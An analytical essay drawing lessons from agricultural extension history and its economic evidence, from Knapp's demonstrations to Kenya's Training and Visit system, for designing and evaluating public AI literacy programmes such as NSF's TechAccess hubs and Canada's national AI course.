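# Lessons from Agricultural Extension for Spreading Safe and Effective AI Use

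## What agricultural extension is and which public AI programmes resemble it

Agricultural extension is organised advice and teaching that brings new techniques and research findings to farmers. Governments have run extension services for more than a century, through farm visits by advisers, demonstration plots, group courses and, more recently, phones. Several governments are now setting up training in artificial intelligence (AI) for the general public, and some of the people behind these programmes cite extension as a model. Anyone designing, funding or judging such a programme therefore has to decide what to take from extension and what to leave out.

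"Extension" covers several different ways of working, and the AI programmes resemble some of them much more than others.

### The main forms of extension

Histories of American extension usually begin in 1903, when Seaman Knapp, an agent of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), set up a demonstration on a private farm near Terrell, Texas. The farmer worked the land himself, using the methods Knapp recommended, and local people put up money to cover any loss. Knapp thought farmers would doubt what an official told them but believe what they or a neighbour had done on an ordinary farm.

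Congress built a national service on this idea with the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. The Act gave money to the land-grant universities, public colleges that states had founded with the help of federal land, to spread "useful and practical information on subjects relating to agriculture" among people who were not their students. Federal, state and county governments share the cost of the resulting Cooperative Extension Service, which has offices in nearly every US county. NCHEMS (2026), an American centre for higher-education policy, describes a trained agent based in the community as the core of the model.

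Training and Visit, which the World Bank financed in dozens of countries from the 1970s to the 1990s, was far more regimented. At regular training sessions, agents learned a short set of messages for that point in the season. They then delivered these on a fixed schedule to chosen "contact farmers", who were supposed to pass them on to other farmers. Most governments dropped the system once the Bank's money ended.

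Farmer field schools began as a response to a pest crisis in Indonesian rice. From 1989, the government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization brought groups of about 25 farmers into a field every week for a season to count insects, compare plots and decide whether to spray. This taught them integrated pest management, which relies first on observation and natural enemies and uses pesticide only when the damage justifies it. Evaluators have generally found clearer gains among farmers who attended than among their neighbours.

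The newest form of extension is advice by phone, through text messages, recorded calls, hotlines and now chatbots. Reaching one more farmer this way costs very little, but the adviser cannot see the field and the farmer cannot watch anyone try the technique.

These forms also differ in what they teach and what counts as success. Knapp's demonstrators and the Training and Visit agents promoted techniques that experts had already settled on, and they succeeded when farmers adopted those techniques and kept using them. A field school could succeed when a farmer inspected the crop and decided not to spray. AI training needs some of each. An agency can send millions of people a message such as "Never approve a payment because a familiar voice asked for it on the phone." But AI literacy as a whole also includes judging when to use an AI system, using it competently, checking its output and recognising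 its risks. Most of that is judgement, which is closer to what field schools tried to teach over a season.

### Why governments pay for advice

The first economic argument for public extension is that knowledge is hard to sell. A farmer cannot tell what advice is worth until the adviser has given it, and by then there is little reason to pay. The farmer can also pass it on to the whole village for free. Private advisers therefore earn less than their advice is worth to everyone who uses it, so they supply too little of it, and mostly to large farms that can pay for tailored advice.

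Some people advise farmers for free, but usually because they are selling something else, so they have little financial reason to recommend buying less or doing nothing. A pesticide dealer, for example, may know a great deal about pests but could lose a sale by telling a farmer to wait a week before spraying.

The remaining argument concerns externalities, the costs or benefits of someone's choice that fall on others. A farmer who sprays too often kills the insects that eat pests and helps to breed pests that survive the poison, which also harms the neighbours' crops. This is a weaker argument for advice than it first seems, because a farmer who cares only about the current harvest may go on spraying even when perfectly informed. Besides teaching farmers, Indonesia banned 57 pesticides from rice in 1986, three years before the field schools began, and later removed the subsidies that had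 made spraying cheap.

This does not justify a public service for every kind of advice. Help with one farm's accounts benefits that farm, and its owner can pay for it. New Zealand and the Netherlands both privatised their state advisory services in the 1990s. Public advisers are also not necessarily neutral. Indonesia's extension workers had earlier promoted pesticide as part of the government's package for growing more rice.

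The first of these arguments is much weaker for AI. AI companies earn money when people use their products, so they have good reason to publish free tutorials, and users can ask the product itself how it works. Basic instruction in how to use AI is not scarce in the way that knowledge of crop rotation was in 1914.

The argument about partial advice, by contrast, is probably stronger here. The same companies have little to gain from teaching a small firm that a spreadsheet would do the job, that a rival's cheaper model is good enough, or that a task is too risky to hand over. Over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that the user could have checked, also creates externalities, because the mistake often harms someone else, such as a patient, benefit claimant or client. As with spraying, training will do less than rules and liability if the user has no stake in getting it right.

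Extension agents taught the results of field trials that their land-grant universities ran, whereas the most capable AI systems come from private companies, which change them every few months. A public adviser on AI would mostly explain those companies' products, and could do what the universities did for seed and fertiliser only if some public body tested the products independently and often.

### The AI programmes as they stand in December 2026

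The public AI programme most like extension is TechAccess: AI-Ready America, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened to applicants in March 2026. Its call for proposals, *TechAccess* (2026), provides for up to 56 "coordination hubs", one for each state, territory and the District of Columbia. Each hub would get $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth year for those that can show a compelling need. Funding all 56 would cost $168 million, or $224 million if every hub got the extra year. There will be one national lead above the hubs, for which NSF expects to pay up to $5 million a year for up to five years. NSF also plans a series of competitions for pilot projects, worth $5 million to $10 million each.

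Extension is part of the design. One of NSF's partners is USDA's National Institute of Food and Agriculture, the federal partner of Cooperative Extension. The institute's job is to connect the hubs to the land-grant universities and their agents. The Labor Department contributes its job centres and apprenticeships, and the Small Business Administration contributes its network of counsellors.

The hubs differ from extension offices in that NSF tells them to coordinate training that others provide "rather than delivering training directly". It leaves the teaching to colleges, job centres and Cooperative Extension itself. NSF also expects each hub to keep a public inventory of AI training and resources, write a state plan, bring together locally important industries, and arrange hands-on help for small businesses and local governments. The closest equivalent to a county agent is an optional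 "AI Deployment Corps", a roster of credentialed practitioners who would help organisations adopt AI.

The hubs' funding fits that narrower role. It comes to about $18,000 a year for each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, well short of one agent's salary. The hubs must also find other support for when NSF's grants end, whereas Cooperative Extension receives money from three levels of government every year.

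NSF wants the programme to make all Americans AI-literate and to help small businesses adopt AI and grow. It says that literacy starts with the questions "Why AI?" and "When AI?". Hubs must report the number of people trained, organisations assisted, hours or dollars saved, and meetings held. These measures lean towards adoption, and none of them shows whether the people a hub reached can spot a wrong answer. NSF describes the list as a minimum, so hubs are free to add a measure that does.

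NSF will choose ten hubs in the first round, twenty in the second and the rest in the third. First-round proposals were due on July 16, 2026, but NSF does not appear to have announced any winners as of early December. Letters of intent for the second round are due on December 15, and third-round proposals are due on July 1, 2027.

NSF points the hubs to the Labor Department's AI Literacy Framework for what to teach. The department issued it in February 2026 as guidance for the public workforce system. It covers five areas: understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, directing it well, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. The framework plays roughly the same role as the material that state university specialists prepare for county agents, with the important difference that its use is voluntary.

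Canada offers AI training directly to learners. In June 2026 its government published a national AI strategy that aims to raise Canadians' use of AI through free training, alongside legislation on matters such as chatbot safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*). The training followed in September. The government runs three courses with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, a research institute in Edmonton (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*). The first is a three-hour course that universities and colleges can offer their students. The second is a six-chapter course for schoolteachers, whose first chapter opened on September 21, and the third is for everyone else.

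That last course is the 90-minute one. Cole (2026), in *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*, reported on November 16 that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had promised it to "every single Canadian" in December, without giving an exact date. Under the more cautious plan announced in September, community organisations would offer the first version and give feedback, and the course would open to everyone later. As far as public reporting shows, the course had not started by December 5.

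The whole initiative costs 13 million Canadian dollars, or about 30 cents per inhabitant. The government expects it to reach up to a million students and more than 50,000 teachers. The planned content includes assessing AI-generated information and recognising bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, which is a lot to cover in 90 minutes. In extension terms, the public course is closest to mass messaging by phone because it is cheap, uniform and brief. The community organisations could make it more than that if they stay in touch with people afterwards.

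The European Union has relied on employers to teach AI literacy, which is not really extension. Article 4 of its AI Act, in the wording that took effect in February 2025, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers bear the duty and the cost, and people outside these organisations get nothing from it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that it and the member states encourage organisations to train their staff, instead of the law requiring them to. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, so anyone planning training in the EU would need the current consolidated text to see where the duty now rests. The change would matter for public programmes because a binding duty on employers creates demand for courses, and without one governments have to find the learners themselves.

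### Who proposed an extension service for AI, and why

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called for "AI Extension" in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (January 2025), before any of these programmes began. He argues that small businesses, unlike large companies, cannot assign employees to study AI. Public universities employ people who know the subject, but they write for one another, in forms that are of no use to a shopkeeper. He therefore wants Congress to direct the universities to work with small businesses through staff who live in the community and earn its trust, as Congress did for farmers with the Smith-Lever Act of 1914.

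Frazier wants these advisers not only to promote AI but also to warn owners about relying on it too much, show them how to compare products, and help them recognise vendors who exaggerate what a tool can do. The essay cites Amazon's experience with AI hiring software, where unrepresentative training data can push the wrong applicants to the top. This is the advice sellers have least reason to give, and it is the strongest part of the proposal.

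The historical part is weaker, because Frazier offers no evidence for the claim that far more farmers would have gone out of business without extension. The number of farms in the United States fell from more than six million in 1914 to about two million today, while extension agents worked in almost every county. The fall might have been steeper without them. But when a new technique raises harvests, prices also fall, and farmers who adopt it late or never can end up worse off than before. Small firms that learn to use AI from a public adviser could face the same pressure on prices if their competitors learn it too.

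Patrick Harker, Mark Hagerott and Ramayya Krishnan made a larger proposal in *Fortune* in November 2025, which Knowledge at Wharton republished. Their Digital-AI Land Grant Act is modelled on the Morrill Act of 1862, which created the land-grant colleges. They want a national system of universities and colleges to train people in every region for AI, with campuses that combine online and in-person teaching, faster faculty hiring, and partnerships between technology firms and poorer institutions. A tax on technology and social media companies, which they call a "digital dividend", would pay for much of it. They fear that AI will otherwise concentrate wealth in a few cities, as earlier information technology did.

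This proposal would build up colleges. It is not a plan for extension, which the article does not discuss, although people sometimes mention the two proposals together. Congress passed the Smith-Lever Act half a century after the Morrill Act to reach "persons not attending or resident in agricultural colleges", and most of the adults who now need to judge an AI system's output at work will not enrol in a college either.

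The fullest case for using the existing extension network came from a workshop that SeedAI, a non-profit organisation in Washington, held on January 29 and 30, 2026. NSF and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for it, and NSF cites it in the TechAccess call as the workshop that scoped the need. About 100 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America* presents their argument that the country already has the institutions it needs. Cooperative Extension has been in nearly every county for more than a hundred years, and small-business development centres have over 1,000 offices. Farmers listen to extension agents because the agents do not work for companies with something to sell, and a new organisation would need years to earn that trust.

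The participants thought the advisers were the bottleneck. Agents, teachers and business counsellors are mostly teaching themselves AI, without much time or support, and each influences many other people. The participants also thought programmes do better when they start from a local problem. For example, staff at New Mexico State University brought up AI with cattle farmers only after working with them and learning that they needed a way to track their animals.

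These findings are plausible, and some agree with what extension workers have long believed, but they are still opinion. SeedAI's staff drew them from recurring themes in transcripts of the discussions, presentations and a survey of participants. The staff report that programmes which begin with a problem "consistently outperform" those which begin with the technology, but no one had measured the difference. Several participants work for extension services or for the federal agencies that would fund the effort, so their high opinion of these institutions is not surprising.

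The workshop's main numerical example has a similar limit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly $10 million in federal money went to 72 land-grant universities for vaccine outreach, and SeedAI reports that the campaign reached twenty million people, at a low cost of about 50 cents each. But the twenty million figure is the number of people who received a message, and it doesn't measure how many of them got vaccinated because of it.

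The participants recommended multi-year funding for local staff, modelled on Cooperative Extension's, and warned that coordination "cannot run on grant cycles alone". But two months later NSF published the call for hubs, which offered three-year grants.

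## Deciding whether to fund a programme: what past ones achieved

Economists have spent decades estimating the return on government spending on extension, and most of the published figures are very high. Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues (2000), in *A meta-analysis of rates of return to agricultural R&D*, gathered 289 studies of farm research and extension for the International Food Policy Research Institute. Their median estimate for extension was 58% a year, according to Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*. The median was 49% for research and 36% for studies that treated the two together.

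A funder should not use these figures in a budget case. Taken literally, a return of 58% a year would turn a dollar into more than $9,000 in twenty years if the proceeds were reinvested on the same terms. In 2014 Terrance Hurley, Xudong Rao and Philip Pardey recalculated the published returns to agricultural research, assuming that benefits earn an ordinary rate of interest once they arrive. The median fell from 39% a year to about 10%, which is still a good return.

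### Why the estimates run high

Research and extension together are estimated to earn less than either does alone, most likely because studies of one credit it with gains that belong to both. A new seed variety raises harvests because a research station bred it and somebody told farmers about it, and the budgets for the two jobs have usually risen together. Choices' *Cooperative Extension System Trends and Economic Impacts on US Agriculture* attributes nearly all the growth in American farm output between 1948 and 2011 to productivity, with research as the main driver and extension as the means of getting results onto farms. It is very hard to tell from such totals how much of the growth would have happened with the research but without the extension agents.

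The ranking of research and extension is no more certain than their estimated returns. *Research returns redux*, the journal version of the same work by Alston, Marra and colleagues, gives averages instead of medians, and research and extension both average 80%. But IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, cites the same studies to conclude that research has much higher returns than extension. Alston and colleagues warn that the raw averages "reveal little meaningful information" because the underlying estimates are often not comparable.

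The more serious problem is that the farmers who get advice differ from those who don't. An agent can meet only a small share of the farmers in a district, and Anderson and Feder explain that agents tend to choose those with larger farms, more money and more interest in new methods. These farmers also have the most to gain from information, so they seek the agents out. Comparing their harvests with everyone else's will therefore overstate the effect of extension, because the difference partly reflects advantages they already had. The same bias arises on a larger scale when a ministry posts more agents to its best farmland.

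*The Economic Impact of Agricultural Extension* (Birkhaeuser, Evenson and Feder, 1989; published in a journal in 1991) reviewed 48 studies, of which only eight estimated a return on the money spent. Few compared costs and benefits with and without a programme. Evenson's later review of 57 studies found widely varying results. Some programmes had worked very well and others had not, so the middle of the range is a poor guide to what any one programme will achieve.

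### The Kenyan dispute

Kenya is probably the most closely studied case in the developing world, and estimates of what its programme achieved changed with the comparison used. Kenya tried the World Bank's Training and Visit system in two districts in 1982 and within about three years had spread it to about 90% of its arable land. Two Bank projects funded it until 1998.

In 1993 Vishva Bindlish, an economist at the Bank, and Robert Evenson of Yale University, who also wrote or co-wrote the reviews above, estimated that additional money spent on the Kenyan system returned more than 100% a year, compared with 28% for the system it replaced. Using a 1990 survey of about 700 farm households in seven districts, they found that farms in areas with more field agents per farm produced more, after allowing for land, labour, other inputs, soil and weather. A government might favour its best areas, so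 they tested whether this had inflated the result. They found no sign that it had, but conceded that it was possible.

Gautam and Anderson (1999), in *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya*, reanalysed the same data. Correcting several processing and measurement errors made the result less robust. They then added a separate term for each region, so that differences between regions were not counted as effects of extension, and could not establish any positive return. Regions with good soil, roads and markets may have had both more agents and bigger harvests, and a single survey cannot separate the effect of those advantages from that of the agents' work. Bindlish and Evenson accepted that they had miscalculated the number of agents per farm, but replied that the correction made little difference to their economic conclusions.

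*Agricultural Extension* (Gautam 2000) followed Kenyan farms over time for the World Bank's evaluation department, which is separate from the staff who ran the projects. In 1997 interviewers from a Kenyan university returned to the areas surveyed in 1982 and 1990. They reached 596 households, including 293 of the original respondents and 62 households of their descendants, and filled the remaining places with neighbours. Gautam could then test whether output had grown faster where the supply of agents had grown faster, a comparison that removes the effect of a region's permanent advantages.

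The simplest calculation showed output growing less where there were more agents. Gautam calls it naive to read this as harm. The ministry had concentrated its agents in the areas that were already the most productive in 1982. Those areas had little left to gain, while the poorer ones were catching up. Once the calculation allowed for each area's starting yields, it showed no statistically significant effect of extension from 1982 to 1990, from 1990 to 1997, or over the whole period.

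This is much better evidence than the original estimate, but it does not prove that the system achieved nothing. Each comparison used between 216 and 306 households, probably too few to detect a modest gain. Kenya had also spread the system so quickly that no comparable area was left without it. Gautam thinks there was probably some early benefit that soon faded.

The rest of the evaluation makes a large effect hard to believe, because most of the visits did not happen. Agents were supposed to visit 10% to 15% of farmers every two weeks, but only 2% of all farmers met an agent in the fields at least once a month, according to the World Bank's summary of the evaluation, *Agricultural Extension* (1999). Even among the contact farmers chosen for these visits, only 7% did. In 1996 the Bank suspended its payments and fieldwork was badly disrupted for most of the year, yet 60% of the contact farmers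 noticed no change.

The agents who did turn up had little new to teach. Kenya's older extension service had achieved one great success, with hybrid maize. It began a national campaign of demonstrations in 1965, and by 1977 half of the country's smallholders were growing the crop. Under Training and Visit, agents kept teaching basics such as when to plant maize and how far apart, which most farmers already knew and the rest could learn from neighbours. Fewer than a third of farmers had heard the advice on fertiliser and pesticides, which is harder to pass on in conversation. A trained adviser in the field could have made a difference there, but Gautam found that the agents' share of what farmers learned about such practices fell over the period.

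Kenyan farmers wanted advice. About nine in ten of those who wanted visits said they would pay for them, on average 60 shillings a visit, or roughly a day's farm wage. But the typical farmer wanted three visits a year, while the programme was designed for agents to visit contact farmers every fortnight. Farmers offered an average of 346 shillings a year, and the service cost the government about 800 shillings per farm.

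### Why governments abandoned Training and Visit

The World Bank promoted the training and visit system in more than 50 countries. *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* (Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, 2006) attributes its collapse mainly to running costs that national budgets could not cover. The fixed schedule of visits needed more staff, and the system cost 25% to 40% more than the services it replaced. In Kenya, salaries took 80% of the operating budget. When the Bank's money stopped, governments returned to their earlier spending levels.

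Convincing evidence of better results might have saved the system, but nobody could produce it. In the Indian state of Haryana, Gershon Feder and Roger Slade found higher yields three years after the start, while a later study in Pakistan found no significant effect over a longer period. Extension also gave politicians nothing as visible to point to as a new bridge or irrigation canal. Anderson and Feder add that the uncertainty about results suited the lenders, because it made failure hard to trace. Extension projects were also easy to design, usually involved a single ministry, and could absorb large loans. International agencies put about $10 billion into public extension over five decades.

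This is a fairly direct warning for funders of AI training. If the TechAccess hubs have only counts of people trained when their three-year grants end, they will be asking state legislatures for money with the same kind of evidence that Training and Visit had.

### The American record

The United States kept its extension service, so its record is much longer. The best-designed study concerns the research side, the agricultural experiment stations that Congress funded from 1887. Many stations opened at existing colleges whose locations had not been chosen with a station in mind, so Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley could compare what happened to nearby and distant farmland once a station opened. Their *Research Proximity and Productivity* (2019) uses county figures from farm censuses between 1870 and 2000. Land close to a new station gained in productivity relative to land farther off for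 about twenty years. The advantage then shrank and is now almost gone.

Kantor and Whalley think the advantage of farms near the stations shrank because extension programmes, cars and telephones carried the stations' findings to farms farther away. If so, extension did what Congress meant it to do. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Extension agents, cars and telephones all spread through the countryside in the same few decades, and the study cannot separate their effects.

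Studies of the modern service report larger estimates but have weaker designs. Yu Jin and Wallace Huffman (2016) compared 48 states between 1970 and 2004 and estimated a return of 67% on public farm research and more than 100% on extension. The states had chosen their own levels of spending, the same problem that undermined the Kenyan figure, though following them over many years provided more evidence than a single survey. Stephan Goetz and Meri Davlasheridze (2017) linked state extension spending to the number of people leaving farming. They calculated that without the service the country would have lost about 137,000 more farmers from the mid-1980s onwards. This comes closest to supporting Frazier's claim that extension kept farms in business, but it rests on the same kind of comparison. It also does not cover the decades just after 1914, the period on which the analogy with AI depends.

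### Advice to firms

Most of the AI programmes are for workers and small businesses, so studies of business advice are more relevant than studies of maize farming. The American equivalent of agricultural extension for factories is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which Congress set up in 1988. Staff from its centres in every state visit small manufacturers and help them with production methods, quality control and equipment, usually for a fee.

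The programme's headline figures come from asking clients what the help was worth to them. Ronald Jarmin, an economist at the Census Bureau, ran a more demanding test in 1999 by matching the centres' client lists to the Bureau's records on individual plants. Between 1987 and 1992, value added per worker grew by 3.4% to 16% more at client plants than at others, depending on how he adjusted for clients having chosen to seek help. Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2018 with data from 2002 to 2007. They found mostly positive effects on productivity, though some weakened once they allowed for a plant's size and industry. Only the gain at plants with fewer than 20 employees held up in every version of the analysis. Clients were also more likely than other plants to stay in business.

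This is moderate evidence, and most useful for its hint about very small firms, which are the least able to assign somebody to work out a new technology. A plant whose owner calls in an adviser may have been about to improve anyway, and matching plants on size and industry does not remove that bias. The width of Jarmin's range gives some idea of how much the bias matters.

Michela Giorcelli found a way to deal with this problem in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019). In the 1950s, as part of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, the United States paid for Italian managers to spend several weeks studying American factories and helped some firms acquire modern American machines. After firms had applied, the US government unexpectedly cut the budget and limited the scheme to a few pilot provinces. Applicants elsewhere had been just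 as keen but lost their places for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Giorcelli traced 6,065 eligible firms from five years before the programme to fifteen years after it.

Firms that sent managers survived longer, sold more, employed more people and became more productive than the excluded applicants. The gap kept widening for at least fifteen years, reaching tens of percent. Firms that received only machines also improved at first, but their gains levelled off. Firms that got both gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. For AI, the closest equivalent to the machines would be a subsidised subscription. On this evidence, it is the weaker purchase if nobody in the firm learns to reorganise work around the tool.

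A randomised trial in India supports the finding about management. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to some textile plants and compared them with others. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The trial covered only 28 plants in 17 firms, but the plants that got consulting were chosen at random, so the firms' own enthusiasm cannot explain the result.

All this help was intensive. The Italian managers were away for weeks, and the Indian consultants spent months inside each plant. The firms were also far behind known good practice, so an adviser could simply show them what better firms did. A 90-minute AI course is much less intensive, and the best uses of AI are still being worked out. A funder who wants to claim effects like Giorcelli's would have to pay for similar help.

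### The test to apply to an AI programme

The Kenyan planners could count visits and the Marshall Plan's could count trips, but neither count measured what the money had achieved. A programme's value is the extra adoption it causes, multiplied by the value of adoption to each person or firm and by how long the benefit lasts, minus the programme's cost. Nearly every part of this calculation depends on what would have happened without the programme.

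A great deal of AI adoption would have happened without a programme. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% by mid-2025, before NSF published its call for hubs. Employees learn to use the tools from colleagues, and software companies build them into products that firms already own.

In an invented but plausible example, a state spends $1 million training 2,000 small firms, and half of them use AI regularly a year later. A report to the legislature might claim 1,000 adopters at $1,000 each. The true cost of each adopter gained through the training depends on how many similar firms took up AI without it.

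| Untrained firms using AI after a year | Extra users because of the training | Cost per extra user |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | $1,250 |
| 40% | 200 | $5,000 |
| 48% | 40 | $25,000 |

The training and the number of certificates are the same in every row. As AI spreads, a programme moves down the table even if its work gets no worse.

Fast diffusion also shortens the benefit. If untrained firms will catch up within a year, the state has paid for only a one-year head start, and in the middle row each extra firm has to gain more than $5,000 in that year to cover the cost. Large gains from extension have tended to come early, while many people still lack the information. Anderson and Feder expect the effect to shrink as the information spreads, until a technique arrives that is harder for people to learn from each other.

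Some AI adoption does more harm than good. A firm that starts sending customers unchecked AI output counts as a success in the table, even though its mistakes may cost customers more than the firm saves. The funder should therefore ask for the value of adoption after subtracting the harm from mistakes, including harm to people outside the firm. The share of firms that have taken up AI should not be the only goal.

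Training looks like a better investment for skills that do not spread on their own. Kenyan farmers learned planting dates from each other, but not fertiliser rates. Asking a chatbot to draft a letter is like the planting dates. Knowing which of its answers to check, and how, is probably more like the fertiliser rates, because a person who accepts a wrong answer often never finds out. If that is right, untrained people will take longer to catch up, so the benefit of training will last longer. The evidence for this is limited, so it makes sense to test it before paying for a national programme.

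Cost matters as much as effect. Cheap advice by text message can be worth funding even if it changes very few people's behaviour, whereas a season-long field school or an on-site consultant has to change a lot. Before receiving a public grant, an applicant should be able to say how many of the people it plans to train would learn the same thing anyway, and roughly when. An applicant that can't should first get a smaller grant to find out, by training some of the people who sign up and comparing them with the rest. The larger grant should wait for the results.

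## Finding out what holds people back

Training turns someone into a user only if lack of knowledge is what stops them. If a bookkeeper does not know how to use a chatbot and also has an employer who forbids it, a free course will not lead the bookkeeper to use one. The constraint that matters is the binding one, whose removal alone would change what the person does.

Farm economists have long studied what holds farmers back, because farmers so often turned down seed and fertiliser that did well in trials. In 1957 Zvi Griliches showed that American farmers took up hybrid maize at very different speeds, depending on how much it would earn them and when seed companies bred a variety for their area. Extension services still tended to treat low adoption as a sign that farmers needed more teaching.

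### Techniques that do not pay for everyone

Hybrid maize, the great success of Kenya's early extension service, stopped spreading in the 1990s. Trials at experiment stations showed that hybrid seed and fertiliser raised yields by 40% to 100%, yet many farmers did without them. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Suri (2011) proposed that this was because a technique can have a large average gain and still not pay for many farmers.

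The data came from a survey that followed just over 1,200 maize-growing households between 1997 and 2004. Ignorance was an unlikely explanation for not planting hybrid maize, because about 90% of the households had planted it at some time, and on average they had first done so 19 years earlier. At least 30% of the households switched into or out of hybrid seed over the period.

In Suri's model, a farmer plants hybrid seed when

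H − N > A + S

H is the harvest per acre with hybrid seed and N is the harvest with ordinary seed. S is the extra cost of hybrid seed and the fertiliser used with it, and A is the cost of getting them, such as a long trip to a dealer. Dividing both costs by the price of maize converts them to kilograms, the same unit as the harvests. Suppose hybrid seed adds 300 kilograms an acre, and the seed and fertiliser cost as much as 200 kilograms of maize. A farmer next door to the dealer gains 100 kilograms, but a farmer whose trip costs the equivalent of 150 kilograms would lose 50 and is right to refuse.

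Suri estimated each household's gain from hybrid seed, using the fact that many had grown maize both with and without it. The average gain in yield was about 60%, but the households fell into three groups. A small group stood to gain about 150% but never planted hybrid seed. They lived far from dealers, who had little reason to set up in remote places because the price of seed was the same all over the country. A larger group gained less, though still a good deal, and planted it every year. The rest gained almost nothing and planted it in some years but not others. None of the three groups needed a lesson on hybrid maize, but the first needed a dealer nearby and the second would have benefited from better varieties.

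The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. Simpler methods applied to the same data gave average gains from about zero to 200%. The model also assumes that farmers know what they would gain, so it can't show whether ignorance holds them back. The argument that ignorance is not the barrier relies on the households' long experience with the seed.

### Obstacles that teaching leaves in place

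Suri's inequality is still useful where the technique is profitable, because other obstacles affect particular terms in the inequality. The first obstacle is timing, since a farmer pays A and S months before the harvest.

In western Kenya, using fertiliser returned about 70% a year on average, yet many farmers did not buy it. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2009), in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, suspected present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present. Farmers have money just after the harvest but do not need fertiliser until the next season, and by then some have spent the money. The economists tested this by offering some farmers free delivery if they bought fertiliser right after the harvest, and making offers to others later. The early offer raised purchases, and later discounts had less effect. According to Suri's summary of the early results, making the offer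 at harvest instead of at planting raised adoption by 17%, about as much as halving the price of fertiliser. When farmers could choose between price schedules, many picked one that pushed them to buy early.

Farmers who had received the offer were no more likely than others to use fertiliser in later seasons, according to J-PAL's *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, a summary from the research network that Duflo helped to found. This is the most useful result for diagnosis, because if ignorance had been the obstacle, a season of using fertiliser should have removed it. Farmers may also have stopped because fertiliser disappointed them, but the high returns on local test plots make that less likely.

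Farmers may also refuse a product because it is bad. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues bought fertiliser and hybrid maize seed in Ugandan markets and tested them. The fertiliser lacked 30% of its nutrient, and less than half of the hybrid seed was authentic. The project sampled 129 farm-supply shops, according to *Does Poor-Quality Hinder Agricultural Technology Adoption?*, a project page from ATAI, a research programme on farm technology. In a 2015 policy brief, *Low quality, low returns, low adoption*, the same economists estimated that a farmer buying these products would lose 12% on average. By 2017 they described the returns as low, and they calculated that authentic products would have given a return of more than 50%.

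Teaching Ugandan farmers to use more fertiliser would have led them to waste money, because the fertiliser was substandard. Farmers could not easily find this out, because nobody can see how much nitrogen is in a bag and a poor harvest may be due to the rain. But distrust is not always justified. When Hope Michelson and colleagues tested fertiliser in a region of Tanzania, they found that almost all of it met the standard, although many farmers there believed it was adulterated. A survey asking farmers whether they trusted the product would not have shown that Uganda needed inspectors, while farmers in Tanzania lacked information and needed published test results.

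A technique can also demand more work than a household can supply. In Rwanda, the government built irrigation canals along hillsides and gave farmers free water. *Factor Market Failures and the Adoption of Irrigation in Rwanda* (Jones, Kondylis and colleagues, 2022) compared plots just below a canal, which could get water, with similar plots just above it, which could not. It found that irrigation raised profits by 43% to 62%, yet farmers irrigated only 30% of the plots that could get water.

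To find out why, Jones and colleagues looked at farmers with more than one plot. Those who irrigated one plot irrigated less on their others. If farmers could easily hire workers, or rent out a plot to somebody with time to spare, irrigating one plot would not affect the rest. The effect was largest in small households, which have fewer hands, and in wealthier ones. A shortage of cash would have mainly affected poorer households, so this pattern suggests that labour was the constraint. In an earlier version of the paper, the economists calculated that removing the competition between plots would raise adoption by at least 21%. The World Bank's case study, *Releasing Economic Constraints to Get Irrigation Working*, describes the response in Rwanda, which consisted of experiments with land and output markets and trials of labour-saving equipment rather than a course on irrigation.

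Finally, a technique may be profitable on average but disastrous in a bad year. Stefan Dercon and Luc Christiaensen used repeated surveys of Ethiopian households and rainfall records to estimate how little each family would have to live on if the harvest failed. Families that would have had less used less fertiliser, since they would have lost the money spent on it just when they had no food to spare. A trial in northern Ghana supports this explanation. Dean Karlan and colleagues randomly gave some farmers insurance against poor rainfall and others cash. The insured farmers invested considerably more in their crops, while cash alone had much less effect.

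### Why people do not use AI

The main difference from extension is that AI is much easier to try. A farmer who wants to know whether hybrid maize is profitable has to buy the seed, give up part of a field and wait a season, and the weather may still make the result misleading. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot can do can open one for free and learn something within minutes. So not knowing that the tool exists, or never having seen it work, is a much smaller obstacle for potential AI users than it was for the farmers Knapp's demonstrations were meant to convince.

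One drawback of quick trials is that people remember the results after they stop being true. Someone who gave up on a free chatbot in 2023 because it invented an answer was right at the time, but the tools have improved enormously since then. This person is now held back by outdated information, and trying the same question again for ten minutes would correct it in less time than a course.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a fairly recent picture of who stays away. Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 51% said they never used chatbots. The share was 34% among adults under 30 and 77% among those aged 65 and over. Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons:

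| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Worried about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Do not trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% |

Not knowing how to use a chatbot is the fourth most common reason, given by 29% of non-users, and a course would probably turn fewer than that into users. Respondents could name several reasons, so many of those who don't know how may also not want to. Only 5% of non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year.

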